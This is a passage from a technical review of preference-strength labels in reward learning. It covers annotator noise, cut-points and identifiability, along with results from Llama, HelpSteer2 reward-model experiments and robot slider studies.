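The penalty stabilizes training, but a strong one makes annotators look less consistent than their labels suggest. Because β is fixed at 1, shrinking the cut-points makes the noise larger relative to the width of a grade. Letting β vary would not help, because training could then shrink the rewards and cut-points together and raise β to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. In a footnote, Knox and colleagues explain that they ignore the temperature because rescaling the rewards has the same effect, but warn that this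 no longer holds when the loss contains other terms.

The ratio between two cut-points is safer to interpret than their size, because rescaling doesn't change it. If "much better" starts at a reward gap six times as large as "slightly better" does, that remains true after any rescaling. However, a squared penalty shrinks the outermost cut-point most, which distorts the ratio a little.

### Comparing annotators

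As with the crowdworkers in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, choices alone are enough to compare the β of annotators who share the same rewards. If one annotator picks the better response with log odds of 2 and another with log odds of 1, the first has twice the β. The grades can then be used to estimate each person's own cut-points.

The comparison is harder if the annotators want different things. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick the first wedding draft 88% of the time, but Ana calls it much better 62% of the time and Ben only 27%. If both use a cut-point of 1.5 for "much better", Ana has a β of 1 and a gap of 2, while Ben has a β of 2 and a gap of 1. Ana then cares more about the difference and is also less consistent. But the same percentages fit if both have a β of 2 and a gap of 1, and Ana's cut-point is 0.75. In that case they differ only in how freely they use the phrase. Collecting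 more labels of the same kind would not show which account is right.

Survey researchers face this problem when they compare groups who answer the same question. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) describes a model in which both the average and the spread of the underlying opinion can differ between groups. The model sets one reference group's spread to 1 and uses that as the unit for the other groups. The comparison still depends on measurement invariance, the assumption that the groups use the answer categories in the same way.

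A person's cut-points can also move from one answer to the next. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains that in the usual ordered models, the distinction between personal thresholds and random error is a matter of normalisation. An annotator who lowers every cut-point by 0.5, and so leans toward the first response, gives the same answers as one who perceives the first response as 0.5 better. If the cut-points drift this way over an afternoon, the model's estimate of noise in the person's judgment will include the drift.

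A developer who wants to give more weight to careful annotators could mistake someone who uses the grade labels unusually for someone careless. Having everyone grade a few of the same pairs would help if people plausibly share a view of them, such as pairs where one answer contains an arithmetic error. The developer could then compare annotators' β and cut-points on those pairs before turning to matters of taste.

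### Noise that varies between comparisons

β can also vary within one person. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two similar ways of declining an invitation are close. A sound medical answer and a fluent one with a subtle, dangerous mistake are far apart, but a reader in a hurry may pick either. In Xing's model, each comparison has its own β, which is low when noticing the difference takes effort. A separate term covers influences such as the order of the options.

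Such variation can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Let β be 0.1 for A against B, 0.05 for A against C and 0.5 for B against C. A beats each of the others 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 55% of its comparisons and A wins 52.5%, so a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A. Xing constructs an example of this kind and proves that no analysis of the choices can recover the rewards in general. Many combinations of rewards, β values and order effects predict the same choices.

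The choices can at least show that a model with a single β doesn't fit. In such a model, the log odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log odds for A over C. Here the first two sum to 0.6 and the third is 0.1. Xing finds mismatches like this, larger than chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Uneven attention could cause these mismatches, but so could pooling votes from people who want different things, so the finding isn't strong evidence of uneven attention.

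Whether grades can distinguish a close pair from a pair with a hidden difference depends on what a cut-point measures. Suppose the close pair has a gap of 0.1 and a β of 2, and the pair with the hidden difference has a gap of 2 and a β of 0.1. β × gap is 0.2 for both pairs, so annotators pick the better response 55% of the time in each.

Suppose first that "much better" starts at 1.5 units of reward. Annotators will then use it for one response or the other about 10% of the time on the close pair and 93% of the time on the pair with the hidden difference (51% for the better response and 41% for the worse). The grades would make the two cases easy to tell apart, because a hidden difference would produce strong and contradictory opinions.

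Now suppose that people say "much better" when a difference is large compared with their own doubt. The cut-point then applies to β × gap. If the cut-point is 3, annotators use the phrase about 10% of the time on both pairs, and the grades can't be used to distinguish the pairs, however many labels there are.

A person who skims two medical answers and misses the mistake would probably say "slightly better", which fits the second account. Someone persuaded by a confident but wrong answer might say "much better", which fits the first. Most annotators presumably make both kinds of mistake, and a single set of cut-points can't represent that.

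Khorasani and colleagues build a training loss for each account. The first loss subtracts the margin for the grade from the reward gap, then divides the result by a noise scale for the prompt. The second divides the gap by the noise scale, then subtracts the margin. With a margin of 3 and a noise scale of 2, the first targets a gap above 3 and the second a gap above 6. They note that their model of noisy choice doesn't determine which is right.

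A weak answer can also come from conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A person deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare may be unable to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers because two strong priorities clash. The same person may not care whether the trolley spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice could look like a coin toss in both cases, even though the first choice matters far more to the person.

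Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report being undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. These reports helped even when they didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. However, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the learner used, and real people may not.

### Counting the gap twice

One way to handle variation in β is to ask people how sure they are and use a higher β for choices they are sure of. This works if confidence depends on things like expertise or how carefully someone read the options, but it goes wrong if people are also more confident when the reward gap between the options is larger.

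Suppose an annotator's β is always 1. On pairs with a gap of 1, they pick the better response 73% of the time and say they are fairly sure. On pairs with a gap of 3, they pick it 95% of the time and say they are very sure. A developer then trains a reward model with β set to 1 for "fairly sure" and 3 for "very sure". β × gap must equal 3 to reproduce the 95%, so the model learns a gap of 1 for the "very sure" pairs. It learns the same gap for the "fairly sure" pairs, although the true gap is three times as large for the "very sure" pairs.

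The developer's model counts the gap twice, once directly and once through β. With the correct gap of 3, it would predict that the annotator picks the better response 99.99% of the time. Training can correct that prediction only by shrinking the gap. The error is worst for the improvements that matter most, because people feel surest about those.

Estimating β separately for each level of confidence doesn't solve the problem. In the wedding draft example, with a β of 2 and a gap of 1, imagine that the annotator says "very sure" whenever the perceived gap is beyond 1.5 in either direction. Over many repetitions, they pick the better draft in 98% of the "very sure" cases and 84% of the others. Someone who knew the gap would calculate a β of 3.7 for the first group and 1.7 for the second, even though the person, the drafts and the noise level were the same in both. The estimates differ because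 the random error that pushes the perceived gap past 1.5 also makes the choice more likely to be right, so grouping choices by confidence partly groups them by their random error.

Economists call this endogeneity, meaning that a supposed cause is partly a result of what it is meant to explain. In *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies*, Dekker, Hess and colleagues (2016) address it with a joint model of how people in the Netherlands value a lower risk of flooding. They treat uncertainty as a hidden variable and infer it from respondents' choices and self-reported uncertainty. They say this avoids the potential bias and measurement error in most applied methods.

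A reward model could predict both the choice and the confidence report from the reward gap and the noise, which would avoid counting the gap twice. Attributing a low-confidence answer to a small gap or to high noise would still require something that changes a person's uncertainty without changing the gap, such as a random time limit.

### Where a unit could come from

Asking about one pair many times gives accurate values of β × gap and β × cut-point, but it doesn't separate β from the gap or the cut-point.

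Khorasani and colleagues prove when several comparisons on the same prompt could separate choice noise from reward scale, assuming the margin for each grade is known in units of reward. Suppose the margins between responses A, B and C are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The prompt's noise scale remains unknown, because giving bonuses of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C would have the same effect as the margins. If all three margins are 1, no set of bonuses can reproduce them, and the noise scale can be recovered.

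A single comparison never meets this condition, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' data have only one distinct pair. The theorem also assumes the exact score for each comparison (the gap minus the margin, divided by the noise), which annotators don't provide. The margins are known only because a developer chose them. In practice, the researchers train a small network to estimate the noise scale from features of the prompt, limit it to between 0.5 and 2, and set its geometric mean to 1. They say the estimate may reflect uncertain annotators, difficult tasks or unclear prompts, but also errors in the models used to produce it, and they do not claim it equals the true noise.

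A unit can also come from a reward whose components are already known, such as the weighted criteria in *The Missing Coefficients*. Each criterion's weight times β can be estimated from choices. If these products are 1.5 and 0.5 and the weights must add up to 1, then β is 2 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The unit is one point on the criteria, so measuring them on a scale with points half as large would halve β. Virk and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights in a similar way. They prove that this fails if people choose completely at random, because their choices then contain no information about the rewards.

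In some experiments the researcher can measure the gap directly. Xing also analyses a dataset of perceptual comparisons and finds that the slope relating choices to the size of the difference varies sixfold between people. In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function and can set the temperature independently, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does for simulated labellers. If they label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%, the same effect as halving the gap.

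Lotteries can supply a unit of reward when nobody knows the rewards. A researcher can set the value of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then offer a person a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and otherwise the worst. If the person is equally likely to choose either when that probability is 70%, the middling outcome is worth 0.7. This value doesn't depend on β, because at any positive noise level a person is equally likely to choose either of two options with the same value. Lowering the probability to 60% makes the gap in value 0.1. If the person then takes the certain outcome 73% of the time, β × 0.1 is 1, so β is 10.

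Helzner uses the same endpoints of 0 and 1 and shows in simulations that this unit may add little in practice. Choices with unknown probabilities determined sensitivity fairly well but gave little information about people's beliefs and utilities separately. Lotteries with known probabilities make the utilities identifiable in theory. But replacing some of the choices with such lotteries, with the total unchanged, narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1% and did not make the estimate of sensitivity detectably more precise. Helzner leaves the design of more informative lotteries to future work, and lotteries close to each person's point of indifference might do better.

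The unit also applies only to the outcomes used to define it. Helzner cites the economist Nathaniel Wilcox's warning that this kind of sensitivity can't be compared across contexts unless the utility scale is adjusted for each. If β is 10 both on a scale from a clumsy wedding message to a perfect one and on a scale from fatal medical advice to correct advice, the noise is equal only relative to each scale's range. Comparing the absolute noise or the stakes would require lotteries that mix the two kinds of outcome.

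## Did strength labels improve language-model reward models?

Strength labels might help a reward model pick the better response more often, which could make them worth collecting even if they can't separate choice noise from reward scale. Developers usually test this with ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the response that people preferred. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change ranking accuracy, so ranking accuracy can't be used to estimate β.

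### Margins at Meta

For *Llama 2*, annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one and graded their choice. The Meta team collected about 1.4 million comparisons in this way. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and report that adding a margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. The final models had these accuracies, in percent:

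| Model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

Any competent reward model should do better on pairs that differ more, so the rise in accuracy with the grade doesn't show that the margin worked. The safety model shows the same pattern on helpfulness pairs, although only a tenth of its training data concerned helpfulness. The pattern does suggest that annotators based their grades partly on text features that a model can detect.

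The helpfulness model's overall accuracy, 63.2%, is below the simple average of its accuracies on the four grades, 66.0%, so weak grades must have been common. An improvement confined to the strongest grade would therefore barely change the overall figure. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, which is a reason to use a margin even if average accuracy hardly changes. The margin's drawback was the wider spread of rewards described earlier, which accuracy doesn't measure.

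A gain from a margin need not come from the human grades either. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports better reward accuracy and downstream results from margins based on the reward model's own confidence, without expensive human annotation. To test whether the grades contribute, one could shuffle them among the training pairs and train again. If the shuffled margins helped as much as the real ones, the gain would not be coming from the grades.

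Meta had dropped the margin by the time of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the margin's benefit was shrinking but gives no figures. Annotators still graded every choice, with "marginally better" as the weakest grade, but Meta trained the reward model only on pairs graded "better" or "significantly better". It used the same filter for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. This is equivalent to using the scaled loss with a weight of 1 for the top two grades and 0 for the others.

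Filtering out weak preference labels can also stretch the reward scale. Suppose an annotator follows the ordered logit model with β at 1, and "better" starts at a gap of 1.5. On a pair with a true gap of 1, the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time. They label it "better" or "significantly better" about 38% of the time, and give the worse response one of those labels about 8% of the time. If the developer keeps only those labels, 83% of them favor the better response, and a plain loss fits a gap of 1.6 instead of 1. The annotator looks more consistent than they are because the filter has removed most of the hesitant answers.

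### The same pairs with three losses

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters on the same 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, separately with the plain, margin and scaled losses. They tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a chosen response above a rejected one. The overall score is the average of four category scores.

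They ran the comparison from two starting models. One was the ordinary Llama chat model with a new output layer, and the other was a regression model they had already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of single responses.

| Starting model | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
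| Chat model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Chat model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss did best both times, beating the plain loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points. The regression model scored 93.0 before this further training. Only the scaled loss raised that score, and the plain loss lowered it slightly.

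The results varied by category. When training started from the chat model, the scaled loss gained 3.2 points on Chat-Hard, where both responses are fairly good, but lost 1.9 on Reasoning. The plain and margin losses tied overall, but the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on Safety and 3.1 points lower on Reasoning.

Wang and colleagues report one score for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars for the reward models. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Choosing the best of up to twelve results on the same test probably raises all the scores a little, and it makes small differences between them harder to interpret.

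The closest thing to a replication was unplanned. After submitting the paper, Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench prompts, often only in a shared opening phrase. They retrained the model that had scored 93.7 without those prompts, and it scored 93.3. That 0.4-point drop, whether due to the lost overlap or to chance, is larger than the margin loss's 0.3-point advantage over the plain loss. The evidence for the scaled loss is stronger, since its lead was larger and appeared from both starting points.

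The comparison also tested margins only at the untuned values 1, 2 and 3, so smaller margins might have done better.

How Wang and colleagues cleaned the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. They averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded about 10% of the tasks because even those three were too far apart. When they put the discarded tasks back, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also averaged all the labels instead of only three, it fell to 92.3. These results support removing contested pairs when the aim is to rank responses correctly, but doing so also removes much of the evidence about how noisy annotators are.

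Wang and colleagues also converted HelpSteer2's older helpfulness ratings into pairs and trained on those with the scaled loss. Models that started from the regression model scored 92.9 with the converted pairs and 93.7 with the direct comparisons. They conclude that the comparisons contain information the ratings lack. That seems plausible, but the regression model had already learned from the same ratings, so the converted pairs had little to add.

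A better reward model is useful mainly if it leads to a better chatbot, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test, the three scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, another automated test, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way. On a third test, MT Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, the scaled version led the plain version by 8.74 to 8.66. Wang and colleagues take the results as support for modelling preference strength, but the differences on the first two tests are well within the error.

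For reinforcement learning, they compared a further refined version of the scaled model, which scored 94.1, with an older reward model trained on ratings. They did not train chatbots on reward models that differed only in their use of the grades.

### Learned cut-points against fixed rules

In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues tested their learned cut-points against margins, scaled losses and soft labels. They trained three smaller language models (Llama with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral and Zephyr with 7 billion each) on HelpSteer2 and then on HelpSteer3. They scored every reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, code and safety at three levels of difficulty. This gives twelve comparisons for each method. The averages below weight the twelve equally:

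| Method | Average accuracy | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cut-points | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin loss | 69.1% | 1 |
| Separate penalty for each cut-point | 68.0% | 1 |
| Free cut-points | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

Symmetric cut-points did best overall, but their advantage was uneven. They beat the best fixed rule by 4.1 points when Llama was trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench. With Zephyr in place of Llama, they trailed soft labels by 3.9 points. Two of their seven wins were by 0.3 points or less.

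The study used one random seed, so it does not directly measure how much results would vary between runs. A separate test gives a rough idea. The researchers shifted different shares of the training labels, up to all of them, by one grade. The average RewardBench score ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, and the model with every label shifted scored highest. If scores can move by several points regardless of how many labels are damaged, an average lead of 1.7 points over the scaled loss is weak evidence.

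Llama with symmetric cut-points and undamaged HelpSteer2 labels scored 48.7% on RM-Bench's hard pairs in the main results, but 41.8% as the baseline for the label-shift test. The overall scores were almost the same, at 65.1% and 65.4%. The difference on hard pairs is unexplained, though the baseline trained for five passes through the data instead of eight, which may account for some of it.

The experiments partly replicate the earlier result for the scaled loss. On RewardBench, the benchmark Wang and colleagues used, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons, including all three on HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench, the margin loss did better in four of six. The scaled loss's advantage may therefore depend on the benchmark.

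Afsharrad and colleagues' main results do not include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can help a developer choose between methods that use strength labels but don't show whether the labels were worth collecting. A separate error analysis compares symmetric cut-points with the plain loss, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the model with cut-points misranked 282, a reduction of 35%. This is the study's most direct evidence that strength labels help, though it comes from a single pair of models.

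The count is also hard to reconcile with the main results. With 2,985 tasks, 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, but this configuration's reported average is 84.3%. RewardBench's equal weighting of categories probably explains only part of the difference, so the two analyses may have used different saved models or different tasks.

### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

Afsharrad and colleagues measured the error margin, which is how far the rejected response's reward exceeds the chosen response's when a model ranks a pair wrongly. The average margin fell 87%, from 3.827 with the plain loss to 0.501 with symmetric cut-points. They conclude that the model trained with symmetric cut-points is better calibrated and makes its mistakes with low confidence, mostly on ambiguous pairs.

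These are differences between raw rewards, and the researchers describe no step that puts the two models on a common scale. Dividing the plain model's rewards by 7.6 leaves every ranking the same but reduces its average error margin to 0.50. Its largest error margin falls from about 20 to 2.6, compared with about 2.5 for the model with cut-points. A difference in scale could therefore explain why the models differ in both average and maximum error margin, although the distributions might still differ between those two points.

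The rewards probably differ in scale. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that the penalty on large cut-points also holds down the rewards. In their runs on HelpSteer3, it kept rewards for held-out responses roughly between −2 and 2. Without it, rewards grew throughout training on the same strength labels. The plain loss has no such penalty, and repeated passes through the data tend to widen its reward gaps. Wang and colleagues stopped after one pass because further training caused overfitting and a much higher loss on held-out pairs, whereas the 2026 study normally used eight passes.

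The raw gaps are still meaningful if a developer reads them as log odds with β set to 1. An average error of 3.83 then corresponds to giving the wrong response a 98% chance of being preferred, and an error of 0.50 to giving it a 62% chance. The plain model would therefore be badly overconfident on the pairs it gets wrong. But a developer could correct general overconfidence without strength labels, by dividing all the rewards by a single number chosen using held-out choices.

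Looking only at errors also favours models that predict small gaps. A model that gave every pair a gap close to zero would have tiny error margins, even though it rated both responses as almost equally likely to be preferred in obvious cases. A calibration test therefore has to include the pairs that the model ranks correctly. One version would collect all the pairs in which the model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, and check whether people prefer that response in about 70% of them. To find out whether strength labels improve calibration, a researcher would rescale both models on held-out choices and then compare them in this way.

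A researcher running such a test would also have to choose between individual votes and averaged labels. HelpSteer2-Preference asked three to five people to label each pair, so the researcher could compare the model's probabilities with individual votes. The averaged labels used in training would make the choices look more predictable, since averaging and filtering remove much of the disagreement.

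### Predicting the grade

A model with cut-points also predicts which of the seven grades a pair will receive. This is a harder test than predicting the winner, because the model's gaps and cut-points must together reproduce the grades people gave.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran it on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with the Llama model. For comparison, they froze reward models trained with the three fixed rules and then fitted cut-points. The last row below is a simple benchmark that always guesses "about equal". Its figures are approximate and come from the label distribution that Wang and colleagues report for the full dataset.

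| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cut-points, learned with the rewards | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Soft labels, cut-points added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Margin loss, cut-points added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Scaled loss, cut-points added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
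| Always "about equal" | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.4 |

The model with learned cut-points beats the constant guess on every measure, so it predicts something about the strength of people's preferences. Its exact accuracy of 29.7% is only about eight points higher than that of the constant guess, which ignores the responses. The lead is wider when predictions within one grade count as correct.

The other three models do worse than the constant guess on every measure. This undermines the paper's conclusion that fitting cut-points afterwards cannot match learning them together with the rewards. Well-placed cut-points should at least come close to the constant guess, since a wide enough middle interval would put every pair in "about equal". The likely problem is that the researchers fitted the cut-points on the same pairs they used to train the reward models. A model's gaps on pairs it has partly memorised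 can differ greatly from its gaps on new ones. On the training pairs, the margin model with added cut-points reached 29.2% exact accuracy and 77.8% within one grade. Fitting the cut-points on a separate set of pairs would make the comparison fairer.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, about 85% accuracy within one grade on held-out data. That result comes from HelpSteer3, where the Llama model with symmetric cut-points predicted the exact grade for about 55% of held-out pairs and about 85% of training pairs. The corresponding exact accuracies on HelpSteer2 were 29.7% and 60.2%.

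Exact accuracy depends on how annotators distribute their answers over the seven grades. If one grade is very common, a model can score well by predicting it often, so the gap between 55% and 29.7% doesn't show that the model judged preference strength better on HelpSteer3. Comparing the 55% with the accuracy of always guessing HelpSteer3's most common grade would show how much the model gained from reading the responses.

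## What happened when robots asked people how much they preferred a trajectory?

Language-model datasets pool answers from many people, but a household robot can learn from one person, which keeps other people's rewards and noise out of the data. The person watches two trajectories (complete motions, such as two ways of carrying a drink to a table) and says which is better. In most of these studies, the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured features, such as speed and height, and the robot has to learn the weights, usually from only ten to thirty answers.

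### The "about equal" answer

The simplest addition to a choice between two trajectories is a third option for people who are unsure. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, argue that forcing unsure people to choose produces noisy answers, and that their uncertainty is informative. Their method, CLAUS, learns costs, where lower is better, and treats an uncertain answer as evidence that the costs of the two trajectories differ by less than some threshold ε.

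The threshold ε is soft. Before normalisation, the weight on an uncertain answer is exp(−(cost difference / ε)²), so the answer gets 37% as much weight at a difference of ε as at an exact tie, and about 2% as much at 2ε. Since people may differ in ε, the method starts from a list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible cost function with a possible ε. Holladay and colleagues chose not to learn ε, so they group the hypotheses that share a cost function and pick questions that separate the groups.

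The researchers tested the method by asking people which of two lines was longer, a task where the true lengths are known. The method needed fewer questions than forced choice and was nearly as accurate. The researchers considered two labels for the third button, "I am not sure" and "About equal". For lines, the two labels mean almost the same thing, because the question is hard only when the lengths are close. For robot motions, they can mean different things, just as "about the same" and "not sure" do for chatbot answers.

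*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the Rao-Kupper model of ties. The band for "about equal" runs from −δ to δ, where δ is the smallest difference the person can perceive, and the chance of picking the first trajectory is σ(gap − δ). The paper's simulations set δ to 1, which gives "about equal" a 46% chance when the gap is 0, 38% when it is 1 and 10% when it is 3. An "about equal" answer therefore makes a small gap more likely without favouring either trajectory. At a gap of 1, the chance of picking the worse trajectory falls from 27% under forced choice to 12%.

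The two thresholds have different units. Holladay and colleagues measure ε in units of cost, separately from the noise in choices. Bıyık and colleagues discuss in an appendix how to learn δ for each user and how to add a temperature parameter β that multiplies the rewards but not δ. The chance of picking the first trajectory is then σ(β × gap − δ), so someone with half the β needs twice the reward gap to clear the same threshold. The choice between cut-points on the gap and cut-points on β × gap, which came up with "much better" labels, therefore arises even with three buttons.

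In simulations on four robot tasks, allowing "about equal" as a third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. Learning also improved, either because there were fewer errors or because "about equal" is itself informative. But the simulated people followed the same formula as the learner. In the user studies, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants had to choose one of the two trajectories.

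Those studies tested a way of picking questions. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move, and the answer could be any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1 would split the range in half, but nobody could tell those speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues instead pick the question with the most information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty the person would have when giving it. Participants found the resulting questions easier. A robot that avoids close comparisons should also collect fewer contradictory answers, which leaves it less evidence about how noisy the person's answers are.

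### From three buttons to a slider

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the buttons with a slider. It runs from 1, a strong preference for the first trajectory, to −1, a strong preference for the second, with 0 meaning no preference.

Their model starts with a person who makes no errors. That person moves the handle in proportion to the reward gap until the gap reaches a personal limit, and for any larger gap leaves it at the end:

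true position = reward gap / limit, cut off at −1 and 1

The limit is the largest reward gap between any two trajectories the robot could show, multiplied by a saturation parameter α. This parameter is the fraction of that largest gap at which the person reaches the end of the slider. The smaller α is, the more often the person uses the ends, and at an α of 1 they use them only for the most extreme comparison.

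The model then adds a normally distributed random error, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to the true position and rounds the result to the nearest available step. (Here σ is a number, unlike the logistic function σ(…).) In the user studies, the steps were 0.1 apart, which gives 21 possible answers.

Suppose a robot shows someone two ways of serving a drink, one with orange juice and one with water, and the reward gap is 3 in favour of the juice. The largest gap among all the trajectories is 10 and the person's α is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the true position is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If the random error is −0.22, the handle lands at 0.38 and the robot records 0.4.

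Without noise, a recorded 0.4 would mean that the gap is exactly 0.4 times the limit, whereas a plain choice would show only that the gap is above zero. Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, without noise, sliders never give a larger worst-case error than choices on the same questions. With σ at 0.35, however, the true positions within one standard deviation of a recorded 0.4 run from 0.05 to 0.75, which correspond to reward gaps from about 0.25 to 3.75.

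A largest gap of 5 and an α of 1 would produce the same limit and the same answer. Wilde and colleagues point out that the two numbers only appear as a product. The robot can still estimate α after enough questions, because it knows which trajectories are available. If it learns from the other answers that the largest gap is 3⅓ times the gap in the juice question, the largest gap would be marked at 2 on a slider with no end. The person must then reach the end of the real slider, at 1, when a gap is half the largest, so α is 0.5.

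As with cut-points, this doesn't reveal the reward scale, because doubling every reward also doubles the limit and leaves the handle at 0.6.

### Placing the handle and choosing a side

The noise in the slider model describes where people put the handle, and it can be converted to β, which describes their choices, if the same error determines both. A person asked to choose would then report which side of zero their noisy handle position would fall on.

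In the juice example, with σ at 0.35, the handle would then land on the juice side 96% of the time. Multiplying σ by the limit of 5 gives a standard deviation of 1.75 in units of reward, roughly equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with β just under 1. The conversion gives choice noise only relative to the slider's limit.

A person can also position the handle inconsistently but choose reliably. Someone who always chooses juice might leave the handle at 0.3 one time and 0.9 the next, depending on how far they feel like dragging it. A model with a large σ would wrongly predict that they sometimes choose water.

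The errors may also not be normally distributed. Suppose someone places the handle exactly right nine times out of ten, but on the tenth mixes up the two videos and puts it at the mirror-image position. For questions with a true position of 0.6, their root-mean-square error is 0.38. They land on the wrong side 10% of the time whether the true position is 0.1 or 0.9, but a normal distribution with that spread predicts 40% at 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.9.

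Noise in slider answers can be used to estimate noise in forced choices only if the same error affects both, the error is about the same size along the whole slider, and the slider answers are centred on the true position. A researcher could check this by giving people the same pairs several times, sometimes with a slider and sometimes as a forced choice.

### The simulations

Wilde and colleagues compared sliders with three-way choice (first, second or about equal) in a driving simulation with ten features. They tested each of 71 randomly drawn sets of reward weights with α values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gave 284 runs per method. Each simulated person answered 20 questions, with σ set to 0.1.

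They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. It equals 1 when the relative weights are exactly right, whatever the reward scale. When the robot picked questions by information gain, the final alignment was 0.79 with three-way choice and 0.90 with sliders. With random questions, it was 0.63 with three-way choice and 0.77 with sliders. These figures come from the appendix table. The main text gives 0.77 and 0.86 for information gain, and 0.64 and 0.75 for random questions.

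The benefit to the robot's behaviour was smaller, because a robot can find the best trajectory without knowing the weights precisely. When queries were chosen by information gain, three-way choice already led to a trajectory worth 98% of the best available reward, and sliders raised this to 100%.

The simulation uses the same noise for both kinds of question. It produces three-way answers by setting the slider's step size to 1, so any noisy position between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes "about equal". In the juice example, the recorded 0.4 would become "about equal", although the person has a clear preference. The comparison therefore shows how much finer answers help if people place a slider handle as reliably as they press a button, and if they call everything up to half their limit "about equal".

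### What people did with the slider

For the user studies, Wilde and colleagues prepared 120 trajectories of a robot arm serving a drink. The trajectories varied in the drink, the speed, the height of the motion, the orientation of a pan and whether the drink passed over or behind it. Because of the pandemic, participants watched videos at home. Before starting, they wrote down their preferences for each factor, to encourage consistent answers.

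The first study had 18 participants and the second had 14. Each person answered 10 questions per method, then saw the best trajectory under the robot's learned model and rated how well it fitted their preferences from 1 to 5. They also answered 10 random slider questions that the robot did not learn from. The log-likelihood below is the logarithm of the learned model's probability for those 10 answers together, so values closer to zero are better.

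| Study | Question type | Choice of questions | Held-out log-likelihood | Rating of learned trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| First | Slider | Random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First | Three-way | Random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second | Three-way | Information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

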